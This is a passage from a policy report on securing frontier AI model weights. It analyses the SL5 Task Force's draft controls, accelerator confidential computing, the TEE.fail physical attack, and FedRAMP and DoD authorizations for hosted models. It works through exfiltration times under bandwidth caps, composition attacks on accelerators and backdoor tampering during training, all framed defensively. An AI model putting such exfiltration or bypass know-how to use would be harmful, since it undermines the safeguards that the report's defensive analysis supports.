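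The Task Force suggests several ways to stay under the limit. The laboratory can remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, combine results, or move a data-intensive system into the enclave. The protected model can also send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out. These methods suit a laboratory whose final product from a week's work may be a short report or a few thousand lines of code.

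This design could not support a public service, because fifty simultaneous answers are far too few and the SL5 network has no outside connection through which to deliver them. A company that wanted to sell the model would have to put another copy on ordinary servers, where a thief would target it instead. The design is therefore most useful for models that a company hasn't released or has decided never to release.

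### What the cap assumes

The Task Force says the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it requires other controls if it isn't. At 10 kilobytes per second, a 20-gigabyte model would take 23 days to exfiltrate.

A thief might also make a large model smaller. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two would cut the file to 500 gigabytes, probably at some cost in quality, and the time to 1.6 years. If the laboratory kept the same model in five enclaves and the intruder got into all of them, each could send out a different fifth. Someone who did both would need less than four months:

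6.3 years ÷ 4 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.32 years

A laboratory should therefore set one total limit for all copies of a model and divide it among the enclaves. The draft doesn't require this, though the Task Force tells laboratories to choose limits that suit their model and their attacker. The draft also leaves blank how often to test for exfiltration, so a laboratory could impose the limit and rarely check whether data can get around it.

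The cap would not protect algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training more effective, because describing them takes far less data than storing weights. A 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross the slower link in ten seconds, and it might be worth nearly as much as the weights to a competitor with enough computing power. RAND points out that such insights can also leak through conversations or a visible screen.

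### Training in more than one building

The rule against network links between enclaves creates a problem for very large training runs, which companies may want to spread over several sites. In a common arrangement, each site has a copy of the model, and after every step the sites exchange updates about as large as the model. For the 2-terabyte model, each exchange would take 6.3 years under the slower cap.

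Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted physical media. This works for delivering a finished model but is unworkable for a training run with many thousands of steps, unless the sites can work for long stretches without synchronizing. Physical transport also puts a complete copy of the weights in a vehicle, and the Task Force says only that the laboratory needs "appropriate physical safeguards".

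The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether a long-distance connection could ever be secure enough, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, the rule could prevent training across several sites. The paper invites proposals for both outcomes. A company planning a multi-site cluster for 2028 needs an answer soon.

### Buildings to intelligence-community standards

Every system with network access to the protected information must be in what the Task Force calls a Red Zone. Red Zones follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical standards, the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most tightly controlled intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors that stop one person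 from following another in. Alarms cover the entrances and the interior. Guards must arrive within five minutes of an alarm if protected material is outside locked containers, as it would be in a room of running servers.

Radio shielding protects against an attacker who reads computers' emissions from outside. Within the weight enclaves, the racks that run protected models need shielding of their own, which must reduce signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies:

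10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10¹⁰

Only one ten-billionth of a signal's power would get through. The Task Force has not settled whether every rack needs this much attenuation, and few commercial buildings offer anything close to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that, outside classified settings, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations.

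The overlay goes beyond the government's rules for cables. A classified facility needs a protected distribution system, meaning hardened or alarmed conduits, only for unencrypted traffic. The overlay requires one for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Lines between facilities also need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

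These rules would affect many people besides those who administer the weights. A researcher's terminal must also be in a Red Zone, where the Task Force bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing. A laboratory would have to move much of its daily research into such rooms or do that work without the protected models.

The government inspects and accredits its own facilities, whereas the Task Force lets a laboratory's chief security officer or site security manager certify that a Red Zone meets the standard. The draft standard rightly questions whether private certification gives meaningful assurance, because a manager under pressure to start a training run has a strong reason to overlook a defect in a wall. An outside inspector would be a better choice, even without government involvement.

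### Sensitivity levels for staff

Under PS-2, a laboratory assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians who work with the weights. Obligations increase with the level. Staff at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions after they leave. Monitoring also intensifies, from periodic criminal record checks to close observation of custodians on the most sensitive systems.

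The March version of PS-3 requires every employee to fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for government security clearances. For the top two levels, the laboratory also interviews the employee and people who know them. A company has no access to intelligence files, so this vetting could easily miss someone who works for a foreign intelligence service. The Task Force acknowledges that private vetting is inherently limited.

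The June version of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers two paths. A laboratory can use the sensitivity levels on its own or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides on their access. The paper describes the partnership as stronger but says that it may need new legal authority. This position is more realistic than the one in the March version, since a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a recruit whom a state has spent years preparing.

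Employment law also makes private vetting harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that gives job candidates the right to request certain investigators' reports about them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that such requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. If the government helped, an agency could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

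The laboratories also depend on foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The Task Force has not worked out how to screen non-citizens or staff abroad to an equivalent standard. If a laboratory had to exclude these people, it might lose more than it would from many thefts.

In the March text, PE-2(3) allows only people at SenL-5 to enter a Red Zone without an escort, yet every terminal on the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone. If each custodian could escort five people, a laboratory with 300 researchers at SenL-4 would need 60 custodians to escort them all at once. The laboratory could instead raise all 300 to SenL-5, but then the highest level would no longer be limited to a small group.

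The June version of PS-3 requires vetting for unescorted access to weight enclaves, which are a much smaller area. Using the same boundary in PE-2(3) would solve most of this problem. Researchers with a lower clearance could work in the outer rooms, while custodians controlled the rooms that hold the weights.

### The missing link to IL6 and CNSSI 1253

The 43 controls are not enough to secure a system by themselves. The overlay has no audit controls, for example, and no rules for disabling accounts. The Task Force intends the complete standard to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's security level for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret, and promises a detailed mapping in a later version. Until it publishes that mapping, a laboratory has to work out which other controls it needs, and no assessor can judge a system against the whole of SL5.

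An unfinished web tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, suggests how the standard would be built. It assembles IL6 from FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the overlay for classified information and the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP. Where these conflict, the one later in the list applies. SL5 would then change some selections and add new controls. The tool also has optional sets of controls for further assumptions, such as that construction firms or the AI itself can't be trusted, but two of the four entries are still called "Placeholder".

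IL6 makes sense for this attacker because CNSSI 1253 already assumes insiders and skilled intruders. But the Task Force's reference list cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, which is based on Revision 4 of NIST's catalogue, while the overlay uses Revision 5. Nine of the overlay's 43 controls belong to the supply chain risk management family, which Revision 4 did not have as a separate family. A mapping to the 2014 tables would already be out of date, so the mapping should start from the 2022 edition.

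Some IL6 requirements may also have no private equivalent. The overlay for classified information assumes that staff hold government clearances, which a company without classified work cannot obtain for them. The Task Force tries to fill that gap with its sensitivity levels, which is one reason the weakness of private vetting matters so much.

### Cost and feasibility

The Task Force gives no total cost. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers entire data centres, so the added cost of security is unclear. Nevo says that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. The paper proposes that the government own the facilities and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department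 does with its national laboratories.

Nevo doubts that companies would pay for this themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and spending heavily on security puts it behind competitors that don't. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility. The Task Force's approach reduces the problem by letting a company put off the most disruptive restrictions if it builds the right walls now, but the company still has to pay for that construction.

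Waiting could also leave companies with buildings that are hard to secure. Companies are planning hundreds of billions of dollars in annual investment, mostly for AI data centres, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. A company can add a two-person rule to a finished building within months, but adding continuous shielding and a separate network for every research terminal would be much harder.

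The outlook is better for facilities that only run finished models. Nevo recommended starting with small prototypes of such facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for them and concludes that they could be built today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

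Requiring fixed software is reasonable for an emergency service but not for a research laboratory that changes its code all day. RAND's design therefore does little to show that the Task Force's main use case is practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. Laboratories would then be doing the work that the standard is designed for without its protection.

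Several organizations are trying to shorten the delay. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. These could show whether researchers can work with signed code, shielded rooms and a 10-kilobyte link. They can't resolve another open question on the Task Force's list, which is whether chip makers will supply accelerators with the security features the overlay requires. Chip makers have to design those features in before production, so laboratories that want them by 2028 need to ask for them years in advance.

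## Controls for AI accelerators

Encrypting the stored weights no longer protects them once an AI accelerator decrypts them to run the model. The accelerator plugs into a server, called the host, whose processor starts it, sends it data and tells it which programs to run. The host can normally read the accelerator's memory, so an intruder who takes over the host can copy the decrypted weights from there.

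Large models add another weak point because each is split across several chips, at least eleven for the 2-terabyte model, and someone could tap the links between those chips. Ordinary monitoring may not detect this. In the slides *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, Guo (2024) warns that accelerators and fast interconnects are hard to monitor and may bypass protections in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

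Chip makers offer a partial solution called confidential computing, in which hardware shields data in use by a program from the machine's operator. The SL5 Task Force wants a stronger version for weight enclaves, the isolated networks that hold the weights. Accelerators in these enclaves would have to protect a model even if an attacker controlled the host, tapped the links between chips or physically attacked the hardware.

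### The path of one weight file

If a laboratory wants to load the 2-terabyte model from encrypted storage, retrain it and save the new version, the protection begins years earlier with the contract for the chips. The SL5 draft uses SA-4, the control on what purchase contracts must contain, to make security features a functional requirement. The laboratory and the supplier must agree on these features well before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

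When the chips arrive, the laboratory tests a sample under SR-5(2). It checks that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware (its built-in software). A sample is enough to reveal a design flaw, which every chip would share. It is a poor way to find a few chips that someone altered in transit. If 5 chips out of 10,000 were altered and the laboratory tested 100, it would have about a 5% chance of testing even one of them:

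1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

At startup, the accelerator verifies its own boot process (SI-7(9)) and accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed (SI-7(10)), even if the host's administrator orders otherwise. An attacker who could replace the firmware could switch off every other protection on the chip. CNSSI 1253 requires boot verification only on devices "capable of" it, but the SL5 draft makes that capability a condition of purchase.

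The accelerator must then pass attestation before it receives the key to the weights. Under IA-3, it signs a record of its startup code and sends the record to the laboratory's key server, which checks that the chip is genuine and is running approved firmware. The host can relay these messages but cannot forge them, because SC-28(3) requires the signing key to stay in a part of the chip that the host cannot access. The draft puts attestation in its guidance on IA-3 but does not select IA-3(4), NIST's enhancement for device attestation, so an assessor who looked only at NIST's text might not check for it.

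Next, the host copies the encrypted file into the accelerators' memory. For SC-49, the draft specifies that hardware must separate the accelerator's secure environment from the host. The accelerator must block the host's access to the memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting before restoring that access. If it did either in the wrong order, the host could read the unencrypted weights.

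SI-7(15) allows only signed code to run on the accelerator, including the small programs that carry out single operations. A compromised host could still run signed programs in a harmful order. For example, running a program that copies a block of memory and then one that prepares results for export could send the weights to the host as if they were model output.

The SL5 Task Force calls this a composition attack and suggests two defences. The firmware can block any sequence of operations that the laboratory has not approved, or the laboratory can merge the operations into a few larger programs and check those. Merging needs no help from the chip maker but means more work for the laboratory's engineers. It is unclear whether either defence is practical for training, retraining and research into a model's internal workings, where the code changes often.

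Each of the eleven or more accelerators holds part of the model, and SC-8(1) requires them to encrypt everything they send one another. They also authenticate each other without relying on the host. The weights remain readable in the accelerators' cores and memory during computation, so SR-9 extends tamper protection to those parts as well as to the key store. A chip that detects tampering might erase its data, though the draft lets each laboratory choose the mechanism. SR-9(1) extends tamper protection to design and manufacturing, since a backdoor added at the factory could bypass all the other protections.

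When retraining finishes, the accelerators encrypt the new weights and the host writes them to storage. Throughout the process, the host handles only encrypted data.

### Validated encryption

FIPS 140-3 is the federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. Independent laboratories test products against it, and a government program validates those that pass. The standard has four levels, and Level 3 requires stronger protection than Levels 1 and 2 against someone who opens the device.

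The SL5 draft requires Level 3 for the encryption devices on lines between facilities. It notes that FedRAMP also requires validated cryptography, but not at so high a level. Government agencies and their contractors can get NSA Type 1 devices, which meet a higher standard than Level 3. The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against a state attacker.

The draft sets no FIPS level for accelerators. It defers to other frameworks such as CNSSI 1253, which calls for validated cryptography on components that support it. A laboratory could therefore use a Level 3 device on a cable that carries encrypted traffic but an unvalidated encryption engine on the chip that decrypts the weights. Accelerators should have a minimum level, even if it initially has to be lower than Level 3.

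### What current chips provide

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how confidential computing works on two generations of NVIDIA accelerators. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the host that the host's operator can't read. The host's processor provides this isolation, so the server needs an Intel chip that supports TDX or an AMD chip that supports SEV.

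The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a session key at startup. By default, the accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies each block into its own memory, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it. If the processor and any switch in between support it, Blackwell can also encrypt the connection to the processor directly, which is faster.

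NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an attestation service that checks signed evidence from both the accelerator and the processor. After this check, the customer can release the model's decryption keys to the virtual machine, so software on the host's processor can decrypt the weights. In the SL5 draft, only the accelerator can decrypt them. A serious flaw in the processor's protections could therefore expose a model on NVIDIA's chips even if the accelerator had no flaw. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) likewise describes a trust boundary that starts at the processor and extends to the accelerator.

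The SL5 Task Force concludes that Blackwell falls short on memory isolation and code verification because both depend on the processor. The comparison with the draft's other requirements is mixed:

| SL5 draft | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|
| SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), signed startup code | Provided; the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed |
| SC-28(3), keys in hardware | Provided for the chip's signing key; the model's keys go to the virtual machine |
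| IA-3, attestation | Provided, but the evidence includes the host's processor |
| SC-49, memory closed to the host | Provided with the processor's help |
| SI-7(15), signed code in a safe order | Verification depends on the processor; nothing prevents composition attacks |
| SC-8(1), encrypted links between chips | Provided for up to eight accelerators |
| SR-9, tamper protection | "Basic" physical attacks only |

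The limit of eight accelerators matters for the largest models. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each hold 1,536 gigabytes, which is too little for the 2-terabyte model. To hold it, each would need at least 250 gigabytes, plus room for the model's working data. Hopper, the older generation, does not encrypt the links between accelerators in its eight-chip mode.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system removes the limit for most models. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection across a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. NVIDIA says the system's chips are in full production. The processors are inside the protected area, so a customer must trust more hardware than the SL5 draft recommends. A training run that spans many racks also needs encryption between them.

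NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, whereas the SL5 draft calls for continuous verification and a log that reveals tampering. The SL5 network has no outside connection, so a laboratory would have to run the attestation service inside that network.

The slowdown no longer seems a good reason to leave these features off. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, with confidential computing on and off. Across 14 combinations of workload and request length, turning it on reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. Only two of the combinations reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. A company running 100 copies of the model would need about four more to make up for the average slowdown. The test did not include training, which moves far more data between chips.

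The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's design by outside researchers, call the design a major step forward but conclude that it protects bulk data better than the information surrounding that data, such as the records that manage messages between processor and accelerator. They add that NVIDIA's proprietary components still make analysis difficult. A laboratory deciding whether a chip can withstand an attack by a state may therefore have to take the supplier's word for much of the design.

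*Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a research system for confidential computing on a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator that does not depend on the host's processor for protection and treats it as a possible attacker. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks the sequence of tasks to counter composition attacks. The researchers tested the system with generative AI models and called it practical. A US laboratory is unlikely to rely on a Chinese company's chip to protect its weights from foreign states, but it could use the design as a model when it negotiates with its own supplier under SA-4.

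### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

NVIDIA's threat model includes some physical attacks, although the SL5 Task Force writes that commercial threat models exclude them. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but include "basic" ones, and one of their goals is that a device tapping the memory or the connection to the accelerator cannot read anything. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the host's memory, and those companies exclude attacks of this kind.

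In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server's memory and works against recent Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted private keys even with one of AMD's newer protections switched on. SecurityWeek reports that they also broke attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators, which depends on the processor's confidential virtual machines.

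Intel (2025) replied that it still considered such attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who worries mainly about hackers on the network or a curious administrator. It is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose attackers might bribe a technician or intercept a server on its way to the data centre.

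Broken attestation is worse than the loss of one server's data, because the key server uses attestation to decide which machines receive the weights. If it accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could buy one, extract its keys and use them to impersonate a protected machine. IA-3 already requires the laboratory to identify each device uniquely, so it can make this attack harder by releasing the weights only to machines on its own list. The attacker would then need physical access to one of those machines, which locked cages (PE-3) and inspections after repairs (SR-10) partly protect.

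Those safeguards are easiest to enforce in the laboratory's own building. If a copy of the weights is in another company's data centre, the owner has to rely on that company's guards and technicians, even though confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust them.

### NIST's overlay for large clusters

NIST has a finished overlay for the kind of cluster that trains large models, but it covers few of these protections. NIST released SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, on May 4, 2026. High-performance computing means supercomputers and similar clusters, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) list AI training among their uses. They tailor 60 controls and enhancements from the Moderate baseline, aiming to improve security without slowing the machines down much.

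The public draft shows how they went about it. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, listed 288 controls and enhancements, all but one of them from the Moderate baseline. They divided a cluster into four zones: one where users log in, one for administrators, one for computing and one for storage. Several of their changes would affect a cluster that holds valuable weights:

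| Control | Guidance in the draft | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Only administrators log in to storage servers | Fewer people can reach the files directly |
| AC-4, information flow | Inspection can use a copy of the traffic, so that the original is not delayed | Staff might spot a theft but would not block it |
| AU-2, event logging | Computing and storage get lower priority than the other zones | Records may be thinnest where the weights are |
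| CP-9, backup | A full backup may not be feasible | Fewer copies to protect |
| SC-4, shared resources | Clear a user's data from an accelerator before the next user gets it | The next user cannot read leftover weights |
| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | May not be feasible inside the cluster | Someone who taps an internal link could read them |
| SI-7, integrity | Covers system files, not files that users manage | A researcher's model may get no integrity checks |

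SC-4 is the only control the draft tailors specifically for accelerators. It protects one user's data from the next user, but not from a compromised host, which can read the memory while the model is running. The draft also omits SC-49, SC-28(3), SR-9 and the three SI-7 enhancements for startup, firmware and code. None of these is in the Moderate baseline. Guo and colleagues added only one control, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once.

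Most of this guidance makes sense for a shared scientific cluster. Researchers bring their own software, so a fixed list of approved programs (CM-7(5)) may be impractical, and they can rerun many simulations if something goes wrong. Contributors to the guidance came largely from organizations with such clusters, including Los Alamos, Sandia and NASA. The owner of a cluster that trains one valuable model has different priorities, because rerunning a job can't undo the theft of the model.

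Guo and colleagues let operators customize the overlay further, and they expected encryption inside a cluster to become more practical as hardware improved. For links between accelerators, it largely has. An agency that trains a valuable model on Blackwell or Rubin chips should turn on encryption wherever the hardware supports it. For links that remain unencrypted, it should use the private networks that the draft suggests as an alternative.

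## Commercial models in government and classified clouds

Federal agencies mostly use commercial AI models through cloud services, which run on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. To sell these services to agencies, a company has to pass an assessment based on SP 800-53. The assessment covers the systems that handle the agency's data, so it includes the copy of the weights that processes those data but usually not the developer's other copies.

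### How the requirements stack

FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the results. It graded services Low, Moderate or High, following NIST's baselines, until it switched to lettered classes in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) matches Class B to the old Low, C to Moderate and D to High, with a new Class A for companies that plan to earn a higher class later. FedRAMP also began calling its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization", because people confused the old term with an agency's authorization to operate.

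The Defense Department's further requirements, called FedRAMP+, add controls and change some parameter values. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites a newer release from December 2025.

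| Level | Information | Confidentiality and integrity | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified | Moderate | FedRAMP Moderate |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified | Moderate | FedRAMP Moderate and FedRAMP+ |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified, and unclassified national security systems | High | FedRAMP High and FedRAMP+ |
| IL6 | Classified up to Secret | High | FedRAMP High, FedRAMP+, CNSSI 1253 and the Classified Information Overlay |

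FedRAMP's baselines do not address national security systems or classified information, so IL6 needs CNSSI 1253 and its overlay. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, most of the FedRAMP+ controls for IL5 also apply at IL6. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*, which follows an older edition of the Defense Department guide, lists SC-7(14) as an addition at IL6. That enhancement guards against unauthorized physical connections, such as a cable plugged into a rack of inference servers.

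The Impact Levels don't set a rating for availability. DISA assesses availability only against the FedRAMP baseline and leaves any further requirements to the contract. The Impact Levels don't cover information classified above Secret, which is subject to separate intelligence-community rules.

### A parameter with several values

Each layer can set a different value for the same control parameter. FedRAMP+ values override FedRAMP's, since adjusting them is one of the purposes of FedRAMP+. DISA treats CNSSI 1253, with its required baselines, as the policy for every Defense system. The SL5 Task Force's unfinished web catalogue applies the IL6 layers in the order shown below and uses the later source's value when two conflict.

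AC-2(3), which disables inactive accounts, shows why that rule needs care. The 90 days in this table is CNSS's real value, while the FedRAMP and FedRAMP+ figures are illustrative:

| Source | Disable an account after |
|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Blank |
| FedRAMP High | 35 days |
| CNSSI 1253 | 90 days |
| FedRAMP+ | 30 days |

If each value simply replaced the one before it, CNSSI 1253 would loosen the limit from 35 days to 90. But CNSS sets minimums, so a provider may keep a stricter setting. It also has good reason to, because DISA can revoke its own approval if a service loses FedRAMP's. A provider that needs both approvals should use the strictest value:

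min(35, 90, 30) = 30 days

Without the FedRAMP+ value, the limit would be 35 days, which is far better than 90 for a researcher's forgotten account that can still open the weights.

### Three services and their weights

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise and its API directly to agencies. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that both had a Moderate authorization under FedRAMP 20x, the program's new, faster process. FedRAMP's marketplace listing shows a Class C pilot certification and one agency authorization. The government version is separate from the commercial one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, it has fewer features, and agencies must send API requests to a dedicated address.

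OpenAI operates the service, but its announcement names no data centre or hosting company, so the location of the weights is unclear from the announcement. An agency can check the assessed boundary in the documents OpenAI shares with customers. Since November 2, FedRAMP's marketplace has also listed the outside resources each service uses, according to FedRAMP's changelog.

The weights behind this service change more often than its certification. In April, the service's models included GPT-5.5. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August, agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through the same product.

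Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, runs on a classified network. Microsoft (2025) announced that DISA had authorized the service in early February 2025 to handle IL6 information in the Azure Government Secret cloud. Microsoft also has approval to run it in a separate Top Secret cloud and, for unclassified work, at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5.

The rules for IL6 determine where the Secret copy can be kept. STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024) reproduces DISA's requirement that IL6 information stay on dedicated infrastructure, in facilities approved for classified processing. A server that runs the model processes Secret prompts, so the server and the weights in its memory must be in such a facility. Microsoft could not meet the requirement by forwarding the prompts to its commercial data centres.

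The third service, Amazon Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from several developers and is available in both regions of GovCloud, AWS's cloud for government customers. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval for those models at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 on June 25. Anthropic announced the same approvals for Claude on Bedrock in 2025. AWS tracks approvals model by model, so a new model does not automatically get the status of an older one.

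Versions of OpenAI's models therefore run in at least five government environments: OpenAI's own service, three Microsoft clouds and AWS GovCloud. Each of the three operators has its own administrators, and OpenAI does not hire or supervise those at Microsoft or AWS.

### What an authorization covers

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP (2026) defines this data as whatever an agency or its users supply to the service, and says the term "ONLY ever refers to data owned by federal agency customers". The weights normally belong to the developer, so they matter to the assessment because they could affect the agency's data, rather than because someone might steal them.

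Because of this distinction, the provider's obligations depend on how and where the 2-terabyte model is attacked. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the government copy threatens the agency's data, so the provider has to guard against it. An intruder who copies the weights from a government inference server could probably read prompts there too, which would make the theft reportable. Copying the same weights from the training cluster, however, exposes no agency data. FedRAMP requires a report only when an incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of those data, so the developer could lose the whole model without having to report it to FedRAMP, though a contract with an agency could still require a report.

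A provider has little reason to include its training cluster in the boundary, because it sets the boundary itself, under rules that FedRAMP designed to keep assessments narrow, and the cluster is its most complicated system. FedRAMP's wording could be read to include the cluster, since "likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context, and tampering during training could give the government copy a hidden behaviour that puts an agency's data at risk. Even if the provider did include it, the assessors would be concerned with tampering and might pay little attention to theft.

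A provider can submit supplementary documents about its training cluster. FedRAMP requires the provider to mark these documents clearly and keep them separate from the certified service, and it does not certify the resources they describe.

Nobody can infer from an IL5 approval that a model's weights are safe from theft. OpenAI and NVIDIA publish the weights of GPT OSS and Nemotron for anyone to download, yet AWS has the same FedRAMP High and IL5 approvals for these models on Bedrock as for OpenAI's GPT models. This is reasonable, since an agency's prompts need protection whether or not the weights are public.

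FedRAMP does not assess a model that a developer delivers as software for an agency to run on its own servers. The agency has to cover that copy in its own authorization or, in the Defense Department, combine a review of the model with the authorization of its host.

Defense approvals have similar limits. DISA grants a provisional authorization to a specific service, not to the company that offers it. An IL6 approval is good evidence that an assessor examined a dedicated environment against strict requirements, but it provides no evidence about the developer's offices, research network or commercial servers.

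### Inheritance and reciprocity

A cloud service often depends on other companies. For example, a laboratory may run its model on servers rented from a cloud company, which keeps them in a third company's data centre. The laboratory can inherit these companies' security controls, such as door locks and disk disposal, but its service needs its own Defense Department approval even if the cloud it runs on already has one.

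DISA also makes the laboratory inherit the cloud company's noncompliance. If the cloud company stops wiping its disks properly, the laboratory's service has the same weakness. The service may lose its approval if the cloud company loses one, and the laboratory remains responsible for the whole chain because it holds the Defense contract. The data centre gets no separate approval. For unclassified services, assessors check its physical security when they assess the service that uses it.

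Reciprocity means that one organization accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. DISA reuses FedRAMP evidence when an accredited independent assessor produced it. According to Schellman, an assessment firm, a provider can reach IL4 in two ways. It can add the Defense controls to a FedRAMP Moderate authorization, or it can start from FedRAMP High, meet general readiness requirements and pass a review of its security clearance policy. The second route may also require the Defense controls.

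The agency makes the final decision to use a service, not FedRAMP or DISA. In the Defense Department, DISA provisionally approves the service, and then an official responsible for the mission decides whether to accept the risk of that particular use. A service suitable for summarizing manuals might be a poor choice for planning an operation, even at the same Impact Level.

Reuse saves agencies much work, but they can rely on it too heavily. In a January 2026 proposal to rename its approvals, FedRAMP wrote that security officials sometimes adopted services without reading the assessment materials because they mistakenly believed someone else was overseeing security for them. It added that its proposed levels "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall", only the amount and depth of assessment material agencies would have.

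The assessment may also be weak. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit."* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product although reviewers could not vouch for its security. Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive information as it moved between servers. The investigation shows that a certification can rest on incomplete evidence, and every agency that reuses such a package makes its decision with the same information missing. It does not show that Azure OpenAI has the same problem.

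### FedRAMP 20x and its evidence

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. That August, it gave priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service needed to be in demand within government, available through a GSA purchasing program and able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months. Providers on FedRAMP's priority list, which began with ChatGPT Enterprise, received extra help before and after approval.

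A provider used to need an agency to sponsor its service before it could enter the pipeline, a requirement that had little to do with security. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) says 20x eliminates this requirement. A small company with a well-protected product no longer has to find a sponsor, but a service can now be certified before any agency has considered using it for a particular task.

FedRAMP 20x also changes what counts as evidence. The older process, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, in which a provider might state that it reviews access to its storage system every month. Under 20x, the provider shows that it meets FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators, which are statements of the outcomes it has to achieve, and it uses automated checks where it can. For example, a program could read the storage system's access list every hour and raise an alarm if a new account appeared. FedRAMP wants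 such data to come directly from an authoritative source and does not accept a generative model's output as a factual record of a system's state.

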